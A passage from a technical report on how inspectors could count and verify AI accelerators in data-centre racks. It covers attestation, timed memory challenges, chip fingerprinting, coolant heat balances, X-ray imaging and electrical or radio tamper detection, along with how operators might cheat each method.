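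However, the answers come from the operator's own equipment. The operator sets the passwords, updates the firmware and decides what is on the network. One small computer could replace all 63 controllers and return whatever list its owner typed in. Even unmodified controllers can report false numbers, because they read some numbers from memory chips that a technician could swap. One such chip, on the cable cartridge, holds the rack's serial number.

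The list may also lack detail. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that encrypt a customer's data and prevent the machine's operator from accessing it. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), NVIDIA's accelerators give the management controller only anonymous health information when confidential computing is on. An inspector might then have to get serial numbers another way.

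NVIDIA's free Fleet Intelligence service gives operators something similar to an inspection tool, though NVIDIA sells no inspection product. A small program on each host processor sends an inventory and health data to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA publishes the program's source code, so an inspector could check what it collects. But operators choose whether to use the service and which machines to enroll, so a room full of accelerators without the program wouldn't appear on the service's dashboard.

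Inventories are still worth collecting, mainly because the inspector can check them against other evidence. If the controllers list 68 accelerators in a rack declared to have 72, the operator has to explain the difference. An operator who falsifies the list has to keep it consistent with the labels on the trays and with any signed replies the inspector gets later.

### How one accelerator proves which chip it is

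Attestation replaces the operator's word with a signature from the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on an NVIDIA H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says the process for a single Blackwell accelerator is identical. With an inspector as the verifier, the steps are:

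1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate that vouches for it. Software outside the chip can't read the key.
2. Each time the chip starts, it combines the fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for this one.
3. The inspector collects a chain of five certificates, running from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks that each one vouches for the next. The operator's driver supplies some of them, so the inspector has to bring a trusted copy of the root. The inspector also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
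4. The inspector sends a nonce, the fresh random number that stops an operator from replaying an old reply.
5. The chip returns a report signed with the attestation key. It contains 64 measurements, each of them a hash (a short code that changes if the firmware or setting it was computed from changes).
6. The inspector downloads NVIDIA's reference files for that firmware and driver, and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA allows.

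According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, attestation produces an overall pass or fail, the nonce, and results for the individual firmware and driver checks.

Every chip has a different key, which is the most useful feature for counting. An operator can put the same serial number on ten boxes but can't make one accelerator sign as two. If the inspector keeps one list of identities for the whole site, the operator also can't get the same trays counted twice by moving them from one rack to another overnight.

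Passing attestation shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. It shows nothing about the other parts in the tray, and it can't rule out a change to the chip's own circuits, because the measurements cover only firmware and configuration.

A chip can fail attestation without any cheating. NVIDIA warned customers that some H100-generation chips could fail after an ordinary repair, because its diagnostics had permanently switched off a faulty memory channel and this changed the measurements. Cankaya sees a general problem here, since a technical mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or malfunction. Treating every fault as a violation would produce enough false alarms to end the agreement, while accepting every excuse would let cheats pass off violations as faults. An agreement would need a procedure for resolving failures, perhaps starting with a retest and ending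 with a laboratory examination of the tray.

### From one chip to a whole rack

Other parts of a rack besides the accelerators can sign statements about their firmware. NVIDIA lists five in a GB200 switch tray: the management controller, a programmable control chip, the tray's small host processor and the two switch chips. A separate security chip signs statements about the software that starts the tray's operating system.

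The inspector gets most of the signed statements through the tray's management controller, not from each part directly. The controller can withhold a statement but can't alter it without breaking the signature. The inspector has to supply a nonce, because NVIDIA's command treats it as optional and lets the controller generate one if it is missing. An operator who controlled the controller could then choose a nonce for which they already had a recorded answer.

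In the GB200 switch tray, most of the signing keys are in small guard chips beside the components. Each guard chip measures the firmware stored for the component beside it, so a valid signature is stronger evidence about the stored firmware than about the switch silicon itself. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists attestation as a feature of the newer NVLink 6 switch chip, which Vera Rubin uses, and of several network cards, including the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3.

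A DGX GB200 rack would produce 234 signed statements, not counting those from the host processors: 72 from accelerators, 54 from switch trays and 108 from network cards. A laptop could check that many signatures quickly.

Even 234 valid signatures don't prove that the parts are in one rack. Each statement shows that some genuine chip received the nonce and answered. A dummy tray with a cheap computer inside could forward the nonce to the real tray in another building and return its signatures. Security engineers call this a relay attack. In a June 2026 conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) said the industry still has to work out how to bind separate components into one trusted system to prevent relay and substitution.

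### What NVIDIA offers for Blackwell and Vera Rubin

NVIDIA built attestation for cloud customers who want to know that a machine is safe before sending it their data, and has gradually extended it to larger groups of chips. NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025) shows that its verification service started with the H100 in July 2023, added early support for checking several accelerators and switches in one request in August 2024, and added Blackwell support in January 2025. The service returns a result for each device as well as an overall one, which an inspector would want if one accelerator out of 72 failed.

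For a GB200 or GB300 rack, an inspector can get the accelerators' signatures but not a protected environment covering the whole machine. Aubrey lists confidential computing as unavailable on Grace, the racks' host processor. This matters less to an inspector than to a cloud customer, because NVIDIA's attestation tool also works without confidential computing and runs on Arm processors, the family that includes Grace. The inspector can find out which chips are there and what firmware they run, but this doesn't prove that the operator isn't watching the work on them.

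Blackwell accelerators in ordinary eight-GPU servers do have the fuller protection. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says confidential computing can cover up to eight of them, with encrypted links between the chips. It also says attestation typically happens once, at startup, whereas an inspector needs it on request, with a nonce the inspector chooses. Fleet Intelligence comes closer, since it checks Blackwell and Vera Rubin accelerators daily or on demand. It doesn't offer attestation for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

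Vera Rubin is the first rack for which NVIDIA advertises a trusted environment spanning all the accelerators and host processors. The earlier Hopper version covered eight accelerators and four switches. The new version might eventually make relays harder, because if the 72 accelerators had to prove their identities to each other over the copper NVLink connections, a tray in another building couldn't take part without a way to carry that traffic. But several months after NVIDIA announced the rack, Nertney and Gilson still described attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as a challenge, so an inspectorate should ask for a demonstration before relying on this feature.

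### A timed task that needs every accelerator

An inspector can also give the rack a task that only the declared hardware could finish before a set deadline. The inspector doesn't need to trust any key or any software on the rack, only to check that the answer is correct and on time. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier system of this general kind, SAGE, which used a protected area of a nearby Intel processor as the verifier to establish trust in a GPU without changing the GPU's hardware. An on-site inspector could use a laptop as the verifier instead.

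Timing a large calculation would be a poor way to find a missing tray, because a rack with 68 accelerators needs only about 6% longer than one with 72, and the efficiency of the program can easily make that much difference. A dishonest operator could also run the rack slowly while the inspector was setting the deadline and at full speed afterwards.

Memory makes a sharper test, because data that doesn't fit has to go somewhere slower. Each Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and can read it at 22 terabytes a second, by Aubrey's figures, so the 72 in a Vera Rubin rack have about 20.7 terabytes. A challenge could work like this:

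1. The operator stops the rack's jobs. A technician unplugs the network cables that leave the rack, except one to the inspector's laptop.
2. The inspector sends a random number called a seed. Each accelerator uses the seed and its own position, from 1 to 72, to fill its memory with data. The inspector chooses a calculation about 1,000 times slower than reading the result back, so filling takes about 13 seconds.
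3. Each accelerator reads its entire memory and computes a short checksum. At full speed this takes 13 milliseconds. It then does the same again in a different order, which depends on the last checksum, and repeats this 1,000 times. That takes another 13 seconds.
4. The accelerators send their 72 final checksums to the laptop. The inspector compares them with the correct ones and notes the time.

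An operator with one accelerator missing could have the other 71 regenerate the missing accelerator's data whenever they needed it. That would add about 184 milliseconds to every 13-millisecond pass, so the test would take more than three minutes.

Storing the missing data in the host processors' memory would work better. Each of the rack's 36 host processors has up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, which it can read at up to 1.2 terabytes a second. The table shows the shortest possible time for a pass if the operator can use this memory freely.

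| Missing from the rack | Data to store elsewhere | Time to read it from host memory | Shortest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | None | 13 ms |
| One accelerator | 288 GB | 7 ms | 13 ms |
| One processor board | 576 GB | 14 ms | 14 ms |
| One compute tray | 1,152 GB | 28 ms | 28 ms |

The test detects a missing tray by a wide margin. Real racks don't reach peak speeds, but at 80% of peak a complete rack would finish its 1,000 passes in about 16 seconds, while a rack without one tray would need at least 28. The test would miss a single missing accelerator, because the host processors could read its data while the other accelerators were busy with their own. To catch that, the inspector would have to fill the host memory too and spot-check it between passes. Someone would need to test whether fast storage drives could defeat those spot checks.

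The inspector needs the correct checksums but can get them without a second rack. Each accelerator's share depends only on the seed and the accelerator's position, so an inspectorate with one trusted accelerator of the same model could compute all 72 shares in about half an hour before the visit. Every rack would need its own seed, or the operator could copy the answers from one rack to the next.

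This kind of test should pose fairly little risk to the operator's secrets, because the seed and the checksums are short and the operator can read both. It does interrupt work, since it overwrites whatever is in memory and any job has to restart from a saved copy. Unplugging the cables is also tedious, because a Vera Rubin rack has at least 144 network sockets on its front.

The inspector could leave the cables in place by choosing a task in which the accelerators constantly exchange data. Each accelerator has 3.6 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth, or 1.8 in each direction if NVIDIA's figure includes both. Its connection to the outside network carries about 0.2 terabytes a second. A tray in another building would therefore take roughly nine times as long to send its share of the data, and the whole task would wait for it. However, such a task would make it harder for the inspectorate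 to compute the answers one accelerator at a time.

Cankaya's verification system includes memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence, alongside devices that record network traffic. The system is meant to establish what work the chips did, which is harder than counting them. Passing a memory challenge also proves only that the rack has at least the declared capacity. That would satisfy an export officer looking for missing chips, but a treaty inspector may worry more about extra ones, and an undeclared accelerator can be left out of the test. A newer chip with more memory could also do the work of two declared ones, so it makes sense to collect signatures before starting the timed test.

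### Recognizing a chip by its timing

If someone extracts an accelerator's key, another device can sign in its name. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, an ICML workshop paper, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips by timing differences, which are harder to copy than a key. These come from small manufacturing differences between chips of the same model.

Their program makes a GPU's many blocks of processing cores race to increase a shared counter. In each round, one thread (a single stream of instructions) in each block waits briefly, adds one to the counter and records its previous value. Which block reaches the counter first depends partly on the individual chip. The values recorded over many rounds form the fingerprint.

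A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. Tee and Happel therefore use a seed to choose the threads and delays, so each seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before a chip is sold, someone runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the results. An inspector later picks an unused seed and compares the new result with the stored one.

The main experiment ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on each of 24 rented NVIDIA H200 accelerators, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs formed the stored record, and the other two were test runs that were each matched to the closest record. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound was 98.5%. In a separate check on eight chips and 16 seeds, different seeds gave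 clearly different fingerprints.

Random guessing would have picked the right chip about 4% of the time, so the method clearly detects real differences, but it is still far from ready for inspections. At 98.8% accuracy, an inspector would misidentify about one accelerator in every 72-accelerator rack, and the number of possible confusions grows with the number of chips on record. The matching also assumed that every test chip was among the 24. An inspector has to detect unregistered chips, including any swapped in for registered ones, and Tee and Happel don't report how often the method would do so.

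The paper also leaves open whether a fingerprint stays the same as the chip warms up, ages, is moved or loses power. A driver or firmware update could plausibly change the timing too, though the paper doesn't discuss this. The effect of losing power matters most in a rack inspection, because pulling out a tray interrupts attestation. A fingerprint could be a good way to confirm afterwards that the same chips came back, but only if it stays the same after the restart.

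Tee and Happel wanted to check a chip's location from far away. A server sends the chip a challenge, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. The estimate is very sensitive to the program's running time. If an operator made a 2.9-second program run 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough for a signal to travel about 2,900 kilometers through optical fiber and back. An inspector standing beside the rack with its outside cables unplugged doesn't have this problem.

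Registering an accelerator by storing eight runs for each of 100 seeds would take about 39 minutes, though all the accelerators in a rack could do it at once. Accelerators already in data centers have no record from before their sale, so inspectors would have to register them on a first visit and rely on attestation or an opened tray to establish what they were registering.

The method's security is also unproven. An operator might learn to simulate a chip well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who had beaten the known ones could still be caught by a new one.

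### Stolen keys, silent parts and makers that rivals don't trust

Physical access weakens attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract attestation keys from its host processors. Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of NVIDIA's protections for its accelerators. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank renting accelerators from a well-known cloud company, but in an inspection, the suspect owns the building and can work on the chips for months.

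The damage from one stolen accelerator key should be limited, because each key identifies one chip. An operator would need 1,000 keys to cover for 1,000 missing accelerators. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU's package to probe it carries a high risk of destroying the GPU, which would defeat the purpose for an operator who wants to divert working ones. A well-equipped state laboratory might still learn to do this reliably, and a software flaw that exposed many keys would remove the need to open each chip.

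Attestation can miss added hardware, because an added part doesn't have to sign anything. It can confirm that the 108 declared network cards in a DGX GB200 rack are genuine, but a 109th card without a key wouldn't appear in the results, and neither would a device that copies traffic from a fiber. NVIDIA's certificates also wouldn't authenticate a module that a cloud company had installed in place of a Vera Rubin tray's BlueField-4. To check for additions, the inspector still has to look at sockets and cables, and sometimes under the cover.

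Trust in a signature also depends on who made the key. NVIDIA creates the keys, issues the certificates and publishes the reference measurements. It also runs its verification service in its own cloud, though an inspector can check the evidence locally with the attestation tool. This is acceptable for a US export officer, who has little reason to think NVIDIA would help a smuggler. A Chinese inspector checking American data centers would be relying on a company subject to American law. Cankaya considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". An American inspector would presumably distrust signatures from Huawei's chips for the same reason.

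NVIDIA's networking documentation allows for third-party verifiers, so a foreign inspectorate could run its own checking software, but the reference values and keys would still come from NVIDIA. A witnessed workload avoids this weakness because its result depends on the rack's memory and speed, whoever made the rack.

The main response to all three problems is to watch the hardware as well as query it. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users of attestation accept only processors known to be in physically secure places. An inspector can't take the operator's word for that, so the security has to come from guards, cameras or seals that the operator doesn't control. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation from every component with tamper-evident cameras and access controls whose records outsiders could check. Cankaya's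 system relies on guards and sensors and uses seals and signing keys only as extra layers.

A camera can record that nobody has removed a tray since the last visit, but identifying the chips inside takes signatures, which don't show where the chips are. If an inspector collects signatures with the outside cables unplugged, and independent cameras record the rack from then on, the operator has little opportunity to extract a key or substitute a tray later. Chips that the operator altered before the cameras were installed would remain a problem.

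According to Aarne, much of the technology already exists, but nobody has standardized it, and a treaty can't require something without a precise description of it. Nertney and Gilson report the same difficulty from NVIDIA's side, with inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. An inspectorate would need those standards before it could query NVIDIA, AMD and Huawei racks in the same way.

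## Measuring from outside: coolant heat, X-rays and electrical signatures

An undeclared part with no signing key won't appear in an attestation report, but it still draws power, gives off heat and blocks X-rays. An inspector can measure these effects without removing a cold plate. The rack can keep running during the heat check, but a technician has to power off a tray and pull it out for an X-ray. None of the experiments described here used a liquid-cooled accelerator board, so the conclusions about NVL72 racks come from calculation or from tests on simpler hardware.

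### The heat balance of a rack

Liquid cooling gathers most of a rack's heat into one pipe, where it is easier to measure than in air blowing out of the back of a cabinet. The calculation is the one that sets the coolant flow, written with mass instead of volume:

heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Water's specific heat is 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin (a kelvin, or K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). If all the heat of a 120-kilowatt rack goes into water that warms by 10 K, the flow is 120 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or 2.87 kilograms a second. At that flow, each kelvin of warming represents 12 kilowatts, so one extra 1-kilowatt device would warm the returning water by a further 0.08 K. A compute tray uses about a twentieth of the rack's power, so removing one would cool the returning water by about 0.5 K.

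The table compares these changes with typical measurement errors.

| Change or error | Heat | Effect on the temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| Extra 25-watt network card | 0.025 kW | 0.002 K |
| Extra 1-kilowatt device | 1 kW | 0.08 K |
| One GB300 accelerator going from full power to off | 1.4 kW | 0.12 K |
| One compute tray added or removed | About 6 kW | 0.5 K |
| Flow meter wrong by 1% | 1.2 kW | Equivalent to 0.1 K |
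| Two ordinary industrial thermometers, worst case | 5.3 kW | 0.44 K |
| Water-glycol coolant mistaken for pure water | About 6 kW | Equivalent to 0.5 K |

The thermometer figure assumes two Class A platinum sensors, a common industrial grade, with errors in opposite directions. The last row matters because many operators use a coolant of about one part propylene glycol to three parts water, which carries roughly 5% less heat per kilogram than plain water. An inspector who assumed it was plain water would misjudge the heat by as much as a whole tray produces. Testing a few drops with a handheld refractometer would prevent this error.

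The inspector can put both thermometers in the same bath beforehand and correct for the difference between them, which might reduce the temperature error to 0.02 K, or about 0.24 kilowatts. With a flow meter accurate to 0.5%, the combined error would be about 0.65 kilowatts, so a 1-kilowatt device would be barely detectable. Flow meters that clamp onto the outside of a pipe are usually less accurate than that, and fitting a more accurate one means opening the coolant loop.

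Changes in workload are a bigger problem, because a single accelerator going idle changes the heat by more than the hidden device would. The inspector would need the rack to run one steady calculation until temperatures settled. Chips of the same model also use different amounts of power for the same work. If 72 accelerators averaged 1.2 kilowatts each and varied independently by 5%, the total would typically vary by about half a kilowatt from rack to rack.

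Some heat also leaves in the air. Fans remove about 15% of the heat from a GB300 tray, which would come to 18 kilowatts in a 120-kilowatt rack. Each percentage point of uncertainty in that share adds 1.2 kilowatts of error, and an undeclared card cooled by the fans might not warm the coolant at all. Removing 18 kilowatts with air that warms by 10 K takes about 1.5 cubic meters of air a second. A 1-kilowatt device would warm that air by a little over half a degree on average, but air leaves a rack unevenly, so the inspector would need many sensors. Vera Rubin's fully liquid-cooled trays avoid most of this problem.

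### What to compare the heat with

Comparing a rack's electricity use with its heat output can reveal a false power reading or a device with its own power supply. It can't show that every device on the rack's bus bar is declared, because a hidden device that takes power from the bus bar raises electricity use and heat by the same amount.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes power use as hard to falsify without physical modifications and suggests using it to cross-check other measurements. If the operator owns the power meter, an inspector could check its readings against the heat carried away by the coolant. To find an undeclared accelerator, the inspector would also need to know how much heat the declared ones should produce during a chosen calculation.

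The heat balance is more useful for finding whole racks. If a coolant distribution unit serves eight declared racks, a hidden ninth rack would add 12.5% to the heat, which even a meter with a 2% error could detect. An operator could cool the hidden rack from another loop, but large coolant pipes are easier to trace than optical fibers. The inspector would still need a timed calculation to rule out dummy trays with heaters inside.

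Operators routinely monitor coolant temperature and flow, so the equipment is familiar. Using these measurements to detect undeclared accelerators extrapolates from that routine use, and published trials on AI racks are hard to find.

### How much of an X-ray beam gets through a cold plate

An X-ray image could show the inside of a tray without removing its cover or cold plates. A technician would power off the tray and lift it out, and the inspector would place an X-ray source above it and a flat detector below. The coolant could stay inside, since a thin layer of water absorbs little of the beam. A tray still resting on its rails would be harder to image because its rear end may be inside the rack.

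The fraction of X-rays that passes through a material follows from a short formula:

transmission = exp(−μx)

Here x is the thickness and μ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly the material absorbs or scatters the beam. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes coefficients for every element from hydrogen to uranium. For copper, μ is about 4.1 per centimeter at an X-ray energy of 100 kiloelectronvolts (keV) and 1.4 per centimeter at 200 keV.

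| Copper in the beam | Transmission at 100 keV | Transmission at 200 keV |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 13% | 50% |
| 10 mm | 1.6% | 25% |

At 200 keV, enough of the beam passes through a single cold plate to make an image. At 100 keV, an exposure through 10 millimeters of copper would need to be about 60 times as long as one without the copper. Some battery-powered X-ray generators weigh about five kilograms, but one with a 150-kilovolt peak can't produce 200 keV X-rays, and most of its output is well below 150 keV.

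Getting enough contrast in an X-ray image is harder than getting enough brightness. A silicon chip 0.8 millimeters thick removes only about 2% of a 200 keV beam, while an extra millimeter of copper removes 13%, so the channels in the cold plate would stand out much more than the chip beneath them. Solder contains tin, which absorbs X-rays more strongly than silicon, so an inspector might recognize an accelerator by its grid of solder joints.

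An inspector couldn't use the same method on a full rack. A beam from the side would cross each tray edgewise, passing through several cold plates, boards and connectors. At 200 keV, fewer than one X-ray in a million would get through 10 centimeters of copper. A beam from above would have to pass through 27 trays.

Cargo scanners at ports use X-rays of much higher energy. At 1,000 keV, about 0.5% of a beam gets through 10 centimeters of copper, so a cargo scanner might produce a picture of a rack. Parts at different distances would overlap in the picture, and the operator would probably have to move the rack to a shielded building.

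### Comparing X-ray images with a known-good board

An X-ray of a tray is of little use without an X-ray of an unaltered one for comparison. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a proposal from a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, lists X-ray comparison with a known-good reference as one of its levels of inspection. According to the proposal, laboratories already use such comparisons to find counterfeit parts, but it reports no test on an AI server.

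*Printed Wiring Assemblies (PWA) and Counterfeit Detection using Non-Destructive X-ray CT Analysis* (Walker, 2022) describes a demonstration at Sandia National Laboratories on a 16-layer circuit board measuring about 28 by 41 centimeters. Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional model. Software then compares each layer with a scan of a good board or with the original design files.

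The Sandia scan showed misaligned layers and a copper ring narrower than the required 25 micrometers. A scan of a small test piece also showed a broken trace. Walker attributed the board's faults to poor workmanship, but a scan could show a deliberate change to the wiring in the same way. Scanning is therefore promising for Vera Rubin's midplane, where an inspector can't trace the wiring by eye.

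The method needed a resolution of 12 to 16 micrometers, so the scan concentrated on the area around one chip. The board was also too large to rotate fully at that resolution, which limited the scan to about 275 degrees. Boards with their components attached are harder to scan, because dense metal absorbs and scatters X-rays and leaves streaks and ghost images. A cold plate would add much more metal than a typical component does. The Sandia slides don't give a scan time or the share of altered boards the method would detect.

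A dishonest operator could also hide a part where an X-ray reader expects to see one. *Stealth Attacks on PCBs* (2024) describes how researchers hid bare chips inside a circuit board and underneath another chip's package. They examined the results in visible light and X-ray images and concluded that such changes are "extremely hard to detect if done thoroughly". The experiments used non-functional devices, so they are better evidence of concealment than of a working attack.

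Finding a change inside an accelerator package is harder still. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) shows part of NVIDIA's Tesla P100, an accelerator from 2016, in a CT scan with a resolution of 0.7 micrometers. The paper describes how stacked layers can hide defects and how large solder bumps distort the image. Newer packages contain more silicon and more memory, so these problems are unlikely to be smaller.

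X-ray imaging of a chip's wiring is getting faster. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes imaging the layers of one integrated circuit with a new detector in just over 10 hours, compared with 210 hours for an earlier measurement. Less than two hours of the data was enough to reconstruct the circuit without a meaningful loss of resolution. This is still laboratory work on a small sample, and imaging a whole accelerator in the same detail would be a far larger job.

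For an inspectorate, time is probably the main limit. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, estimate that detailed methods such as CT and taking chips apart take days to weeks per device. A simple overhead X-ray is much faster, so an inspector could use it to count accelerators or look for an unexpected board, then send only suspicious trays for CT.

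### Could X-rays damage the memory?

Operators have reason to ask whether X-rays could damage an accelerator's memory, which is expensive and can't be replaced separately from the rest of the package. The available tests suggest that a short exposure is fairly safe for DRAM, the type of memory used in accelerators. SMT007 Magazine (2025) reports a test in which engineers exposed a chip package containing DRAM to X-rays in steps of 50 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). They tested the memory after each step and found no errors, even at a total of 350 rads.

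*Minimising radiation doses* gives much higher damage thresholds of 15,000 to 50,000 rads for DRAM and 5,000 to 15,000 rads for flash memory, which keeps its data without power. It also warns that published figures vary by orders of magnitude. In *Effects of X-ray Exposure on NOR and NAND Flash Memories*, Sharma, Sivakumar and colleagues found no corrupted data after a normal two-dimensional X-ray. But some dense flash memory that stores three bits per cell can develop errors after only 50 rads.

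An inspector should therefore ask the technician to remove the storage drives before an X-ray, as Lenovo's return procedure already requires. Flash chips that hold firmware would remain on the boards, so the operator should check them after the X-ray, and the inspector should repeat attestation once the tray is running.

The direction of the beam also affects the dose. Gupta, Chng and colleagues at Intel observed that a circuit board shields the memory mounted on it. A copper cold plate should shield the memory better than the board does. If the source is on the cold-plate side, the copper absorbs most of the low-energy X-rays, which would otherwise add to the chips' dose without improving the image much.

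X-ray inspection still carries some risk. The chip maker NXP calls it "invasive" and warns that it can shift a device's performance. An inspection agreement would need to set a maximum dose, and both sides should test that dose on spare trays first, since none of these experiments used a modern accelerator.

### Finding an altered board by its electrical response

Every powered part on a circuit board connects to the board's power wiring, so adding or replacing a part slightly changes the wiring's impedance, which is how strongly it opposes alternating current at each frequency. An inspector can send a weak signal into the unpowered board, measure the response across many frequencies and compare it with the response of a genuine board.

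Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *PDNPulse* on seven kinds of board, using signals from 300 kilohertz to 3 gigahertz. They touched the power wiring with probes that cost about $20 each, connected to a standard laboratory instrument. They altered some boards themselves, and for others they bought counterfeits or treated another manufacturer's version as the counterfeit.

| Board | Sample | Difference to find | Result |
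|---|---|---|---|
| Custom microprocessor board | 4 boards with switchable additions | Added microcontroller, resistor or other circuit | All found, no false alarms |
| Arduino Due, a small hobby computer | 5 genuine, 5 altered | Three added circuits | All found, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z1 development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | All found, no false alarms |
| PYNQ-Z2 development board | 3 genuine, 2 altered | Recycled main chip | Errors with a single threshold |
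| PC motherboard | 4 from one production line, 3 from another | One different transistor | All found, no false alarms |
| Intel network card | 3 genuine, 3 counterfeit | Cheaper parts and circuits | All found, no false alarms |
| Arduino Uno | 13 official, 26 from other makers | Different parts on the same layout | All found, no false alarms |

The motherboard result is the most encouraging for an inspector because the method detected one small transistor on a board with hundreds of components. But the samples are small, and a perfect score on seven motherboards doesn't establish a low error rate for thousands of trays.

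The PYNQ-Z2 errors came from ordinary variation between chips made at different times. Two genuine boards with chips from different weeks could differ more from each other than a genuine board did from an altered one. Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting references from each production batch. For an AI rack, the inspectorate would need to know which batches and approved substitutes the maker used, especially with designs like Amazon's that change from one tray to another.

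Accelerator boards would be difficult to inspect with electrical measurements. Designers place capacitors near a chip to keep its voltage steady, and these can mask an added part. In a simulation with six capacitors, measuring at a single point was no better than chance at identifying a concealed microcontroller, unless the probe was at the same spot. Measuring between two points on either side of the microcontroller worked much better, but accuracy fell when the researchers doubled the number of capacitors. An accelerator that draws 1,400 watts at around one volt needs well over 1,000 amperes, so its board needs many capacitors.

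An inspector also has to reach the power wiring. In a GB300 tray, some suitable points may be accessible at level 2, but in a Vera Rubin tray, a cold plate covers the whole processor board. In the network-card experiment, Zhu and colleagues also detected the counterfeit cards through a power pin on the motherboard they were plugged into, though the difference was smaller. An inspector might similarly measure a Vera Rubin processor board through its edge connector after a technician slides it out. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the reference board would need an identical cold plate because the metal could affect the measurement.

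### When there is no genuine board to compare

An inspector may be unable to get a trustworthy reference tray, particularly when the hardware's maker also operates it. In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tried replacing the genuine board with a simulation based on its design files. They built a board with room for 242 components, added capacitors to imitate tampering, and scored how far each measured curve was from the simulated one.

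The correct version always scored lowest against its own simulation, but sometimes only narrowly. The matching board scored 30 against the simulation of a board with three capacitors, and a board with one capacitor missing scored 33. The missing capacitor belonged to a neighboring power network, which probably explains the small difference. Most other mismatches scored above 1,000.

The simulation also has to include small electrical imperfections in each component, which even suppliers may not know precisely. An accelerator tray has far more parts than the test board, plus metal plates and coolant, so it would be much harder to simulate accurately. An inspector would also have to confirm that the maker's design files describe a legitimate board.

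*ChipletQuake* (2025) describes measuring impedance from inside a chip. The method could in principle reveal changes in a package that combines several pieces of silicon, as AI accelerators do, but the inspector would depend on a measuring circuit inside the hardware under suspicion.

Power use is another kind of signature. Thummala and colleagues recorded a microcontroller's power use during a standard task and trained a machine-learning model on recordings from unaltered devices so it could flag unusual recordings. Extending the method to a rack would take new experiments as well as larger sensors, because an accelerator runs thousands of operations at once, rather than one simple task at a time, and changes its speed as it warms up.

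### Radio waves inside a closed tray

A radio signal bouncing around inside a metal case changes when someone inserts an object or moves a part. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) used this effect in *Anti-Tamper Radio* to monitor a working Dell server with two antennas inside the case. Over 10 days, while the server's workload rose and fell, a robot pushed a 1-millimeter-thick needle 40 millimeters into the case at 117 positions.

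The system usually distinguished the needle from normal changes caused by fans and temperature, though it missed some insertions. It worked better when the researchers ignored the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most during normal use. They had already excluded parts of the server that the radio waves barely reached, so a real installation would need more antennas to cover the whole case.

This is the closest of the experiments to an inspection of running AI hardware, but the server was air-cooled and twice as tall as an NVL72 tray. Staat and colleagues note that radio sensing works poorly within a quarter of a wavelength of a metal wall, and the middle of a 44-millimeter tray is only 22 millimeters from its top and bottom. By that rule, sensing at frequencies below about 3.4 gigahertz would work poorly everywhere in the tray, although the experiment's frequencies went up to 9 gigahertz.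 Cold plates would create more blind spots, but Vera Rubin trays have no fans to disturb the signal.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tested a thinner needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer. With signals spread over 7 gigahertz, the system detected every insertion. Such a wide band could interfere with licensed radio services, so they also tried a 20-megahertz band, with which the system missed 77.2% of the insertions. In both tests, a panel inside the case that changes how radio waves reflect stayed at one setting. When the researchers tried 50 random panel settings with the narrow band, the system missed between 36% and 70% of the insertions at one frequency. The panel also makes the signal harder to predict for someone who has practiced on a copy of the computer.

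In a data center, this system would work as an electronic seal. It compares the tray with an earlier measurement, so it can't find a device that was already inside when that measurement was taken. The inspector would have to examine the tray first and then install the antennas. The inspector would also have to supply battery power, because Staat and colleagues treat even a brief loss of power as a possible breach. Each authorized repair would require a new reference measurement. Operators might refuse to have the antennas in their trays, since an inspector could use them to pick up stray signals from the processors.

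## A proposal to inspect by random sample: many quick looks, few disassemblies

A site with 1,000 NVL72 racks has 18,000 compute trays. Opening or X-raying every one would take a small team years, so an inspectorate will have to examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote two proposals in 2026 that rely on sampling. The first, which MIRI posted in May, covers physical defenses and how deeply to inspect. The second, the working paper from June, covers a complete verification system.

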